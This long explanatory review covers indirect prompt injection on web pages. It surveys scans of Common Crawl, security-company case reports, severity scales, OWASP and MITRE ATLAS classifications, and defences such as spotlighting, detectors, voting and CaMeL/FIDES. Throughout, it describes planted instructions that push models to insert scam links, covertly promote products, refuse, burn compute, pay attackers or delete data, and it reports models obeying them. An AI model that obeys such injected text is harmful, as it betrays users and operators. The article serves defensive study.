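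The high error rates arose instead because some pages didn't fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The code of a web page can be many times longer than its readable text. When a page didn't fit, the model produced no usable summary. These failures shouldn't count as resistance, because the model never reached the point of following or rejecting an injected instruction. They also left the user without a summary, the same result as a successful refusal attack.

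The errors explain only a small part of the gap, however. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML from 1.1 to about 1.4 per cent, and the rate for the whole response from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Plain text is still nearly three times as risky as HTML. The pages that caused errors were presumably the longest, so the models might have handled them differently, but the format itself seems to matter.

With plain text, small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed the instructions most often, in 8 per cent of runs, while the other groups did so in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent. Across all formats, the two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, followed them in 5 of their 800 runs.

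The proprietary models also pointed out the injection most often, in 25.1 per cent of runs, compared with 4.8 per cent for the small models. But in six cases a model recognised the instruction and obeyed it anyway. One switched to German, and others gave the requested output along with a warning about the page. Such a warning alerts the user, but an operator who counted every warning as a successful defence would have miscounted these cases.

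The 1.6 per cent is not the chance that an instruction on the web will work. The researchers sampled different wordings, so a joke that appeared once counted as much as a text with a thousand copies. If the sample included instructions in headers, the rates for the other three formats are too low, because such instructions would normally reach the model only in the last format. The test also covered a single summary, whereas an agent might read many pages and act on them.

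### Google's sweep

Google also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then had people review the results. As in the other study, most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection.

Google sorted the rest into pranks, helpful guidance, search optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious instructions. It published examples but no totals. The only figure it gave was a 32 per cent rise in the malicious group between November 2025 and February 2026, which could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

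The malicious group consists of attempts to steal data or destroy files. Instructions that promote a business or keep AI agents away are in other groups, so the rise in malicious instructions doesn't show whether these other kinds became more common. Google describes even the malicious instructions as mostly experiments and pranks by individual site authors. It found few that used the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025, but it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

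Two of Google's examples are more elaborate. One is a long promotional instruction that seems to come from an automated tool for search optimisation, which fits Microsoft's discovery of ready-made tools for planting notes in an assistant's memory. The other is a page that loads endless text. Google suggests that the author hoped to waste resources or cause a timeout. A human visitor would have no reason to open the page, so it affects only automated readers. Google doesn't report that any agent was affected.

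### Cases from security companies

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 published findings from the company's own monitoring in March 2026. It gave each category's share of cases but not the total number. Demands for irrelevant output made up 28.6 per cent of cases and attempts to destroy data 14.2 per cent. Attempts to push a site up AI recommendations and attempts to make an AI system refuse a page each made up 8.1 per cent, and unauthorised payments 6.2 per cent.

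These proportions are very different from those of Khodayari and colleagues, who found only 157 instructions, or 1 per cent, that tried to run harmful commands. Unit 42 also found 37.8 per cent of its instructions in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm this for only 236 of their 15,387. A security company's monitoring probably picks up more malicious sites than a general archive does. Either way, a figure such as "14 per cent of injections destroy data" applies to one company's collection, not to the web as a whole.

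Unit 42 describes 12 cases in detail. The instructions on one site are meant to make an agent buy running shoes, those on another request a $5,000 payment, and those from a spa in Costa Rica request only positive reviews. Unit 42 rates each case's severity by its author's intent, so a case can rank as critical even if the instruction has never worked.

The most prominent case is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that screens adverts to approve the page. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI advert review, but also says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working advert checker. It therefore found only an attempted bypass. The attempt is still significant because, unlike most people who put such instructions on the web, its author wanted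 to cheat customers and went to some trouble over it.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by Forcepoint in April 2026, describes ten cases that include several of the aims discussed here. One site instructs AI systems to send users to its own address. It closely resembles the site with 1,262 copies reported by Khodayari and colleagues, but they withhold site names, so the match can't be confirmed. Another instructs AI systems to credit its author in summaries and suggest hiring him as a consultant. Two try to make the model refuse to respond, one by claiming that the copyright owner has forbidden any response.

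Sewani treats all ten as attacks and concludes that they lead to real-world actions, but gives no example of an AI system that obeyed. Some of the interpretations also seem to assume too much malice. The copyright notice could be a blogger's sincere objection to AI. A label in the other refusal site's code describes the text as "AI funnies". Sewani reads this as a disguise in case someone inspects the code, but the label may be accurate.

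Sewani also argues that shared templates point to organised tools, but people can independently copy the same phrase from a blog post. Khodayari and colleagues, who had far more templates to compare, drew no such conclusion. Help Net Security compared the Google and Forcepoint reports that month and noted that neither had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

In July 2026, Zscaler listed ten websites linked to the attacker who was selling the fake $3 licence key, including the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had described in March as a separate case. The same attacker therefore seems to have been trying several kinds of bait, including restaurant bookings, visa applications and image rights. The site with the $5,000 payment request also appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's reports. Adding up the companies' cases would therefore count some sites more than once.

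### Later counts

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, October 2026) examined only the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems. Nearly all of those headers told agents where to find further information. Only 30 sites tried to give agents orders, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. A few sites used headers to keep agents away.

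Andrews also tested three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent. By default, they noticed instructions in the test headers but didn't act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. The sample is small, but it suggests that a casual phrase in a user's request can give a website more authority than the user intended.

Andrews's company, Signals Corps, published a similar scan a week later. It checked files that 113,457 websites provide specifically to guide AI systems, and found injection attempts in two. The low number is somewhat reassuring, since these files might seem an obvious place to plant instructions.

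According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security company Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and came close to 1 per cent of all the prompts it observed. That is more than 1,000 times the rate of eight pages per million, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one prompt can contain many pages, emails and files, and Check Point sees only the systems it monitors. Its detector may also raise false alarms, which would greatly inflate the figure if most of the matches are as innocent as those in Common Crawl. Still, the figure is a reason not to treat the web scans as a measure of what AI applications actually read.

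### What the scans miss

The Common Crawl scans miss email because it is private. Microsoft has found promotional links in email, which shows that people do use that route. Gibney reports in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that it can work, at least in a laboratory test of an email summariser with no safeguards. Neither result shows what share of ordinary emails contain injected instructions. Email providers could measure this, since they already scan messages for spam.

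Common Crawl also skips pages that require a login and sites that forbid crawling, which excludes most social media. Google says that people have found injections on social media and that it plans a separate study. The low share of instructions found in comments and forum posts may therefore be misleading.

A site can also show its instructions only to certain AI readers. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A site that treats all bots alike would therefore show Common Crawl the same text as it shows an AI agent. But a scammer who targeted one assistant could show everyone else a harmless page, and a scan of Common Crawl's archive would miss the instructions.

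Searching for known phrases misses instructions that are disguised or unusually worded, and most instructions in languages other than English. It also misses text inside images, which an agent that works from screenshots could read. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their count as a lower bound.

The search method affects which kinds of instruction a study finds, as well as how many. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of their instructions directly try to replace the model's task, and they suggest that defenders look for this pattern first. But they had searched for phrases that do this, so a polite request for a joke or an advert could hardly have appeared in the results. The same bias probably makes injections on the web look cruder than they are. Pranksters may copy a well-known phrase without caring whether it works, but a seller who tests the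 wording on several chatbots would soon drop any phrase that the models had learned to recognise.

None of the scans records how many AI applications visited the affected pages. A single instruction on a popular comparison site could reach more users than a thousand copies on servers that nobody visits. Companies that run AI applications keep logs of the pages their products fetch and could search them for the same phrases. This would give a rate per answer, which is closer to what a user needs to know than a rate per page.

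## How serious each kind of harm is

The web scans count a request for random numbers and a link to a fake bank as one instruction each, so the counts don't measure how much damage each could do. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 published a four-level severity scale for instructions on web pages.

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Slower or poorer output, with no lasting harm | Forced long output, nonsense, notices that keep AI readers off a page |
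| Medium | Biased reasoning or output outside financial matters | One-sided reviews, a job applicant's hidden praise, making an assistant refuse to read a page |
| High | Direct financial gain for the attacker, or delivery of scams and phishing | Promoting a phishing site, unauthorised payments, getting a scam advert past an AI check |
| Critical | Attacks on infrastructure, on the model's integrity or on private data on a large scale | Deleting a database, leaking sensitive data, crashing the host machine |

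Unit 42 rates an instruction by what it would do if it worked, because it has little information about which instructions succeed. A security team that has just found an instruction on a page has the same problem, so the scale can help it decide what to look at first, but is much less useful for estimating harm.

### Where the scale gives odd results

Denial of service appears at three of the four severity levels. Forced long output is rated low, a refusal medium and a crash critical. This makes some sense, because a crash affects every user and a long answer affects only one. But a web page can crash the host machine only if the model that reads it can run commands there, and many chatbots can't.

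The word "intent" can also be misleading. Unit 42 associates protective motives with the low level, but it rated one page critical even though the page's crash command was apparently meant to stop AI systems from collecting its data. The rating depends on the most destructive action the text requests, regardless of the writer's motive.

A bare one-line request to delete a database also ranks as critical, but it would work only on an agent that has permission to delete one and obeys a stranger's command. The phishing site that posed as a betting platform ranks one level lower, even though it needs only a chatbot that recommends it and a user who wants to bet. An attack that has never worked can therefore rank above one that regularly succeeds.

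Unit 42 does not distinguish between amounts of money within a severity level. It rates an instruction to buy $45 running shoes as high, the same as one to transfer $5,000. It rates the spa's demand for positive reviews as medium, a level meant for non-financial matters, although the spa presumably wants good reviews to help sell treatments.

No severity level clearly covers attacks that run up large hidden bills. The low level includes only "minor" resource exhaustion, the high level mentions direct financial loss to users, and the critical level concerns commands that could crash the system. An attack that added $50,000 of needless reasoning to an operator's bill would not be minor, but it would not crash the system either, and the loss would fall on the operator rather than on users.

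### Expected loss

An alternative is to estimate how much an instruction costs people on average:

L = N × r × c × a × d

As before, N is the number of questions, r is the retrieval rate and c is the compliance rate. The share of users who act on the tainted answer and lose money is a, which combines the earlier rates for clicks and for losses after a click. The average loss per victim is d.

This example uses invented numbers to estimate the losses from a scam link in a comment on the baking blog. Users ask one million questions for which the application could retrieve the comment, and it does so for 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. The model includes the link in 2 per cent of those cases, or 200 answers. If 5 per cent of the users who receive these answers act on the link and each loses $200, 10 victims lose a total of $2,000.

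The figures below compare the aims using the same 200 answers. They are also invented, except for the cost of computation, which follows from 7,000 extra reasoning tokens at the earlier price of $10 per million.

| Aim | Share of answers that cause a loss | Average loss | Total | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam link | 5% | $200 | $2,000 | Users |
| Covert promotion | 20% | $3, for a worse tin | $120 | Users |
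| Refusal | 100% | $0.10, in wasted time | $20 | Users |
| Resource exhaustion | 100% | $0.07, in computation | $14 | The operator |

Here users lose $2,140 and the operator loses $14. An operator that counted only its own losses would have reason to fix the cheapest of the four problems and ignore the most expensive.

The formula can also test Unit 42's ranking of the deletion command. If losing a database costs $500,000 and agents read the command 10,000 times, the command's expected loss exceeds the scam's $2,000 only if more than one reading in 2.5 million deletes a database. Agents that manage databases could easily exceed that rate, but chatbots that answer questions about baking almost certainly don't.

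### Which terms researchers have measured

Compliance is the best-measured term, although rates range from well under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent depending on the model, the attacker's aim and the test. Researchers have also measured retrieval, but mostly on fixed collections of documents, which are a poor guide to live web search. Operators can count the relevant questions in their own logs.

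The evidence for the last two terms is much weaker. No one has published a click rate for scam links in AI answers, and the ebook experiment gives only a rough maximum for covert promotion. The reported losses come from cases with no known injection, and they probably overstate the typical loss because people have less reason to report small losses.

Because the terms multiply, an error in one changes the total by the same factor. The scam link costs users $100 if the compliance rate is 0.1 per cent and $50,000 if it is 50 per cent.

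Combining rates from different studies adds a further error, because the formula gives the right answer only if each rate describes the people who reached that stage. The average user may act on 5 per cent of links, but the comment may come up mainly for people who want to log in somewhere. If they act on 25 per cent, the loss would be $10,000.

### What the formula leaves out

**Lasting memory.** The formula counts each tainted answer once. If each of the 200 answers also left a note in the user's saved memory, and each note affected ten later answers, there would be 2,200 tainted answers in total. Removing the comment from the blog would not remove the notes. Respan (2026), which sells tests for AI agents, calls this kind of injection a "standing compromise".

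**Loss of trust.** A cook who loses $200 may stop believing the chatbot's correct answers, including its warnings about other scams. The operator may lose a customer, and the baking blog may lose a reader even though the blogger did nothing wrong. These losses could be larger than the theft, but they are hard to measure in dollars.

**Harm to competitors.** If the promoted loaf tin is as good and as cheap as the others, the user loses nothing and the formula gives a loss of zero, but a rival shop still loses a sale. Economists might call this a transfer rather than a loss, since the promoting shop gains that sale. But if injected instructions regularly determine which shop gets the sale, shops have less reason to make better tins.

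An operator should estimate the harm from health and financial questions separately from the harm from other questions, because an average can combine thousands of trivial answers with a few that affect someone's health or savings. Money is also a poor measure of the harm to a patient who stops taking a medicine.

A small business would need to know the chance of a loss it couldn't afford, as well as the average loss. Ten certain losses of $200 have the same expected value as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million. A large bank could treat the two alike, but a small business might not survive losing $2 million.

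### Agents that can pay and send email

In the chatbot example, 95 per cent of users lost nothing because they never acted on the link. If an agent can pay without approval, no user needs to click, so all 200 cases could end in a payment. At $200 each, the loss would be $40,000, which is 20 times the loss with the chatbot. If only a quarter of the agents could pay without approval, the loss would be $10,000.

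A payment limit changes d instead. If an agent can spend at most $20 without approval, an attacker can't take $200 in one payment but might take several small ones. Unit 42 found pages designed to make agents spend money in ways that might look routine, including one meant to sign the user up for a paid plan and another meant to make the agent donate.

Email can increase N, because an agent that obeys an instruction to forward a message may expose other agents to it. If each compromised agent compromised 0.5 others on average, the original 200 would lead to 100 more, then 50, and so on, for a total of about 400. If the average were above one, the number would keep growing until there were no new agents to compromise or someone stopped the message. Email could also raise a, if people find messages from a colleague's account more convincing.

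### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. It ranks types of application weakness, so its order does not measure harm to users. A vote by practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking. The other quarter comes from incident data, which OWASP used for the first time (Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

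Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's ranking of LLM risks, though on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says the count is low because companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims didn't notice them.

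The choice of databases may matter too. Respan reports that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Vulnerability databases record software flaws, so a hidden advert probably wouldn't appear in one even if thousands of shoppers saw it.

Some injections may also fit other categories. An agent that buys a fake licence key has obeyed an injected instruction, but it also had too much freedom to spend. OWASP calls the second problem excessive agency, whatever caused the model to misbehave. If each incident gets only one category, the purchase could count as excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers a separate OWASP report on agents. The article's headline is hard to reconcile with the low count unless the two OWASP documents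 cover different incidents or sort them differently.

Resource exhaustion falls under unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth to sixth in OWASP's ranking. OWASP now emphasises that an attacker can cause expensive computation with almost no money or effort. The category also includes copying a model by querying it repeatedly, so its rank reflects more than concern about bills.

Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh in OWASP's ranking. It ranked near the top in the incident data, although practitioners had placed it near the bottom. This is some evidence against Clop and Teglia's suggestion that links, promotion and denial of service are potentially more harmful than misinformation. The evidence is weak because OWASP counted incidents rather than losses, and much misinformation comes from models' own mistakes.

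### How MITRE ATLAS classifies them

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organised by what the attacker does and why. In version 2026.07, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and most of the damage belongs under a goal called Impact. This separates the cause from the result more clearly than OWASP does.

In ATLAS, MITRE's *External Harms* also distinguishes harm to the organisation, to its users and to the general public. A scam link fits its subcategory for financial harm. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, defines this in *Financial Harm* as a loss of money or property through theft, fraud or pressure. Covert promotion of a legitimate product fits less well, because a cook who buys a slightly worse tin may not have been defrauded.

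Hidden bills fit MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, which covers attempts to raise a victim's costs, including through prompts that make an agent use more resources. A refusal attack is harder to classify. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* describes flooding a system with requests or sending inputs that need a lot of useless computation, and a planted review that blocks a single answer does neither.

| Aim | Unit 42's level | Closest OWASP category for the result | Closest ATLAS entry for the result |
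|---|---|---|---|
| Scam link | High | Misinformation, if the answer misdescribes the link | Financial Harm |
| Covert promotion | Medium, for one-sided reviews | Misinformation, if the praise is misleading | External Harms |
| Refusal | Medium | No clear match | No clear match |
| Resource exhaustion | Low or critical | Unbounded consumption | Cost Harvesting |
| Unauthorised payment by an agent | High | Excessive agency | Financial Harm |

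MITRE labels each technique by its maturity, as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", rather than by its severity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by this label to separate emerging threats from mature ones. Direct prompt injection is "realized", while indirect injection, poisoned document collections and poisoned memory are only "demonstrated". PromptRiskDB lists cost harvesting as "feasible", the lowest of the three.

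Financial harm is labeled "realized", but the entry covers losses from many kinds of attack on AI systems, so the label doesn't show that an injected link has cost anyone money. It also doesn't measure the size of a loss, since a technique could be labeled "realized" after a single theft of $10.

### When an attempt counts as an incident

The OECD's incident monitor distinguishes incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could lead to harm. Its entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* labels the promotional memory notes an incident. The site's explanation, marked as AI-generated, is that the harm is real because Microsoft tracked actual attempts and identified the organisations behind them.

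Microsoft counted only attempts, so "hazard" would fit the evidence better than "incident". If attempts counted as incidents, so would all 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, including the requests for random numbers. The entry also overstates the number of companies, as some news reports did.

MITRE was more cautious about the same kind of attack. It still labeled its entry on poisoned memory "demonstrated" in version 2026.07, months after Microsoft's report. The two sources differed only in their threshold for classifying the attack, though a researcher who compared them without reading the entries might conclude that they disagreed about the facts.

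Incident counts would be easier to interpret if databases separately recorded whether someone planted an instruction, whether an application followed it, and whether anyone suffered a loss.

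## Which defences stop which aims

Operators can make an injection less likely to work even if they can't predict the damage it would do. General defences include marking outside text, training the model to resist injections, filtering what it reads, combining several separate answers and restricting what an agent may do. Most tests of these defences, like most injection benchmarks, concern data theft and unauthorised actions.

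### Marking outside text as untrusted

The simplest defence is to mark the recipe page as outside material. *Robustness via Referencing* (2025) describes a version, often called spotlighting, in which the software puts special tokens around the page so the model can more easily tell it from the cook's question. The software can also reinforce the question by repeating it after the page.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested both methods on GPT-4o in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. Attacks succeeded in 34.3 per cent of trials without a defence, 22.4 per cent when the software repeated the request and 18.9 per cent when it marked outside text. Marking adds little overhead, so it seems worth doing, but attacks still succeeded more than half as often as they did without a defence. The four settings are those of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which most injected instructions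 are for actions such as making a payment, so the results are weak evidence about links and adverts.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's and user's instructions over anything in a document. In one method, they train it on prompts that contain an injected instruction, each paired with two answers. One answer does what the user asked and the other follows the injected instruction, and the training makes the first more likely.

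*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing harmful output injection. It planted equal numbers of four kinds of instruction: to insert a phishing link, promote a product, claim falsely that the user had run out of credit or needed to pay, and imitate a technical fault. A language model tailored each instruction to the document and the user's task. The test did not cover resource exhaustion.

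When models answered questions about short passages, a plain injected request succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro in 83 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 70 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31 per cent. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini specifically to rank instructions by source, but it still obeyed the injected request 76 per cent of the time. All four models now have successors. These rates are far higher than the ones developers report for data theft and payments on their 2026 models. Some of the gap must come from the newer models and different tests, but it fits the suspicion that models are worse at resisting requests that look harmless.

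The test may also have been harder for the models than a real product would be. In their formal description, Geng and colleagues join the user's instruction and the document into one text. If the actual prompts did the same, the models had no role tag to show where the document came from, and training them to rank sources can't help much without such a tag.

GPT-5 completed the user's task in 81 per cent of the attacked cases, and the attack succeeded in 70 per cent. At least 51 per cent of its answers must therefore have served both the user and the attacker. Most of these probably contained inserted links or adverts, because a false error message would usually replace the answer.

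### Detectors and sanitisers

A detector is a classifier that examines outside text before the main model reads it. If it flags the text, the application can reject the request or leave the document out. A sanitiser instead tries to find and delete the injected instruction, so that the model can still use the rest of the document.

Geng and colleagues compared eight defences on 13 datasets, mostly with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with a plain request and with a standard mix of known tricks. The last column is the average score out of 100 for the user's task without an attack. It combines several quality measures, so it is not a share of correct answers.

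| Defence | Type | Plain request | Known tricks | Task score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56% | 72% | 74 |
| SecAlign++ | Training | 4% | 7% | 58 |
| PISanitizer | Sanitiser | 11% | 4% | 74 |
| DataFilter | Sanitiser | 37% | 22% | 63 |
| PromptArmor | Sanitiser | 50% | 58% | 74 |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 26% | 12% | 55 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 27% | 22% | 72 |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 30% | 25% | 66 |
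| AttentionTracker | Detector | 0% | 0% | 15 |

AttentionTracker stopped every attack in these two tests, but it also blocked most harmless documents. SecAlign++ stopped nearly every attack with a smaller loss of useful performance. It replaces the application's own model with one trained to resist attacks, so some of its lower score may reflect a weaker starting model. PISanitizer had the best balance between stopping attacks and remaining useful, with no loss of useful performance.

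Detection can be much weaker on long documents than the averages suggest. PIGuard cut the success rate of plain requests from 86 to 15 per cent on short passages, but only from 85 to 80 per cent on long government reports. An operator whose chatbot reads whole web pages should therefore test a detector on whole pages.

Detectors also don't seem to be better at catching the injections that are more likely to succeed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two production detectors and then ran the same injections on two small models without any other defence. Injections the detectors had missed succeeded 39 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for those they had caught.

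Phishing links and manipulated rankings or reviews make up only a small share of the attacks in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a large benchmark for detectors that work on web pages. A detector could miss most of them and still score well overall, so a high score may be weak evidence that it catches injected links and adverts.

Detecting a refusal attack doesn't stop it if the application then refuses to answer. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the application returned a fixed rejection message whenever a detector flagged the text. That counts as a successful defence, but a cook who asked for a baking time still doesn't get one, which is all the attacker wanted. The application could avoid this by dropping the flagged comment and answering from the rest of the page. Resource exhaustion is harder to detect, since the filters that Kumar and colleagues tried failed to flag the problems they planted.

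Planted text that contains no instruction is even harder to stop. Geng and colleagues also tested false facts meant to mislead the model. These succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without a defence and in 44 to 82 per cent with seven of the eight defences. The eighth, AttentionTracker, blocked nearly everything. A shop's invented reviews or a scammer's fake phone number would probably get through too.

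Geng and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence do better than fixed test sets suggest. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same finding.

### Answering from each document separately

When an application puts ten documents into one prompt, a single poisoned document can affect the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this by dividing the documents into groups and having the model answer from each group separately. If the retriever returns k documents and each group contains w of them, the number of separate answers is

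m = k / w, rounded up

Each poisoned document can spoil at most one of the m answers. The software then picks out the keywords in each answer, counts how many answers contain each one and keeps only those with a high enough count. Finally, the model writes a new answer from those keywords, without seeing the documents again.

Suppose the shop's chatbot retrieves ten reviews of the loaf tin and reads them in pairs. Four of the five answers say that the coating flakes, and the fifth says there isn't enough information because one of its reviews is a blocker. If a keyword needs three votes, the chatbot keeps "flakes" and drops the claim that there isn't enough information. It would also drop a scam link in one review, which would get only one vote.

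Xiang and colleagues report that the method cut attack success from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent, for both planted false answers and injected instructions. They also proved that, on one set of questions, it would answer at least 38 per cent correctly, whatever a limited number of malicious passages contained. Without an attack, its accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary system. However, the models are old, and the researchers set out to prevent inaccurate answers, not adverts or refusals. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines answers from overlapping samples of the retrieved documents, but its tests also used text planted to cause false answers.

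Voting works only if the useful honest documents outnumber the malicious ones, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. The Chinese firms that publish articles in batches could publish enough to outvote the honest pages. Voting can't help when the cook asks for a summary of one page, because there are no other documents to outvote it. It can also remove a true fact that appears in just one document, such as the address of a small shop's real website. It wouldn't prevent resource exhaustion, because the model would still work through the planted puzzle when it read the group of documents containing it.

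Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest a stricter version for product recommendations. A model reads each review alone and may only fill in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software then adds up the results and picks the best products. A planted review can still tick every category for its own product, as an honest-looking rave could, but it can't lower the score of a rival tin. It also can't insert a link or an apology, because the categories are fixed. The researchers argue for this design but don't test it. It would also miss a complaint that fits none of the categories, such as a flaking coating.

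### Limiting what an agent may do

Some designs accept that a model may obey an injected instruction and try to prevent the consequences. The basic rule, given in *Flowsh* (2026), is to permit an action only if the decision to take it is based entirely on trusted inputs.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this rule with two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program specifying which tools to call. The second reads outside text but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes along the second model's output without showing it to the first. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps outside text from influencing the planning model.

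CaMeL also tracks where each value came from. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL rules that required important values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields. In their damaged-goods case, such a rule would reject a refund amount taken from the buyer's evidence.

FIDES, a Microsoft design, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything that combines the two becomes untrusted, and the software checks the labels before each tool call. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks off, and none with the checks on.

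The security checks greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. Averaged over the four AgentDojo settings, the basic agent without checks completed about 84 per cent of its tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 50 per cent. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed about 61 per cent. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, but in that comparison the basic agent had the same checks, which had already stopped much of its work.

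Many of the failures were intentional. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks forbid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may have good reason to follow outside documentation, and that a system can make exceptions for selected text. Each exception depends on someone's judgement that the text is safe. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes helpful instructions from third parties, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) found that designs of this kind completed very few tasks even without an attack.

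Other designs show a similar trade-off. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which applies rules to each tool call. With a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, but completion of user tasks under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, a large increase for an operator worried about resource exhaustion. Narisetty and colleagues cite a much smaller loss for CaMeL, which completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

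### Why a link in a summary gets through

Suppose the cook asks a protected agent to summarise the recipe page, where a visitor's comment contains an instruction to add the scam link. The plan has one tool call, which fetches the page as the cook asked. The second model reads the page and writes a summary that includes the link. The agent makes no further tool calls, so a permission check has nothing to block. An advert for a loaf tin or a false message that the page is unavailable would reach the cook in the same way.

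CaMeL's designers largely agree that it doesn't stop an injection from changing the text an agent produces. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which shares three authors with the CaMeL paper (Debenedetti, Fabian and Tramèr), gives the example of an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another step, but it can change what the email says, and the paper states that CaMeL's type of design cannot prevent this. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper itself lists text-only harms as an explicit non-goal.

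By default, FIDES doesn't check replies to the user, because Costa and colleagues treat them as inconsequential. They point out that an email could make the second model produce an empty summary, which amounts to a refusal attack. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks covertly promotes a particular place by making the agent recommend it to the user. Costa and colleagues say they do not protect against such attacks, and they did not count them as real injections. The zero for FIDES therefore doesn't show that it stops covert promotion.

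Limits on actions can still reduce the harm that follows from an answer. They can stop an agent from paying a scammer, or from saving a promotional note if the software treats memory changes as actions. A fixed plan can prevent an injection from adding tool calls, but it wouldn't stop the second model from reasoning needlessly about a planted puzzle.

### Checking the answer as well

One response to this argument is to treat the chatbot's answer as an action. FIDES already blocks outgoing emails and messages that contain an untrusted link, and an operator could apply the same rule to answers. But when a chatbot searches the web, almost every useful link is untrusted, so the operator would still need a link check to decide which ones to show.

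Costa and colleagues suggest marking or blocking untrusted text in the reply, though they warn that blocking could make the agent much less useful. Marking would work well in an answer that combines the user's own notes with one outside email. But an answer about banana bread might come entirely from outside pages, and marking every sentence wouldn't help the user find the planted one.

*Robustness via Referencing* has the model state which instruction each part of its answer serves, and a filter removes any part that doesn't serve the user's instruction. In the paper's example, this removes a phishing link. But the filter depends on the model reporting the right instruction, and a model that mistakes a comment for the user's request might label the link as serving the user's instruction.

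The application could also check each claim against its source. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a product recommender cite a review for every advantage and disadvantage. The cook could then see that all the praise for one tin came from a single review. But the cook has to read and count the citations, and they can't show why the answer left out a rival. A planted claim that is true would also pass this or any other fact check.

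### Defences against aims

In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the effect, and "argued" means the verdict follows from how the defence works. "Unknown" means no test or clear argument was found, though one may exist. Geng and colleagues pooled their results for links, promotion and refusals, so "tested" in those columns doesn't mean each aim has its own success rate. The table omits link checks, memory controls and spending limits because each addresses a narrower problem.

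| Defence | Inserted link | Covert promotion | Refusal | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text | Argued: may help | Argued: may help | Argued: may help | Unknown |
| Training to rank sources | Tested: helps, but varies by model | Tested: helps, but varies by model | Tested: helps, but varies by model | Unknown |
| Detectors and sanitisers | Tested: mixed results | Tested: mixed results | Tested: mixed results, and blocking the request also denies an answer | Tested: mostly failed |
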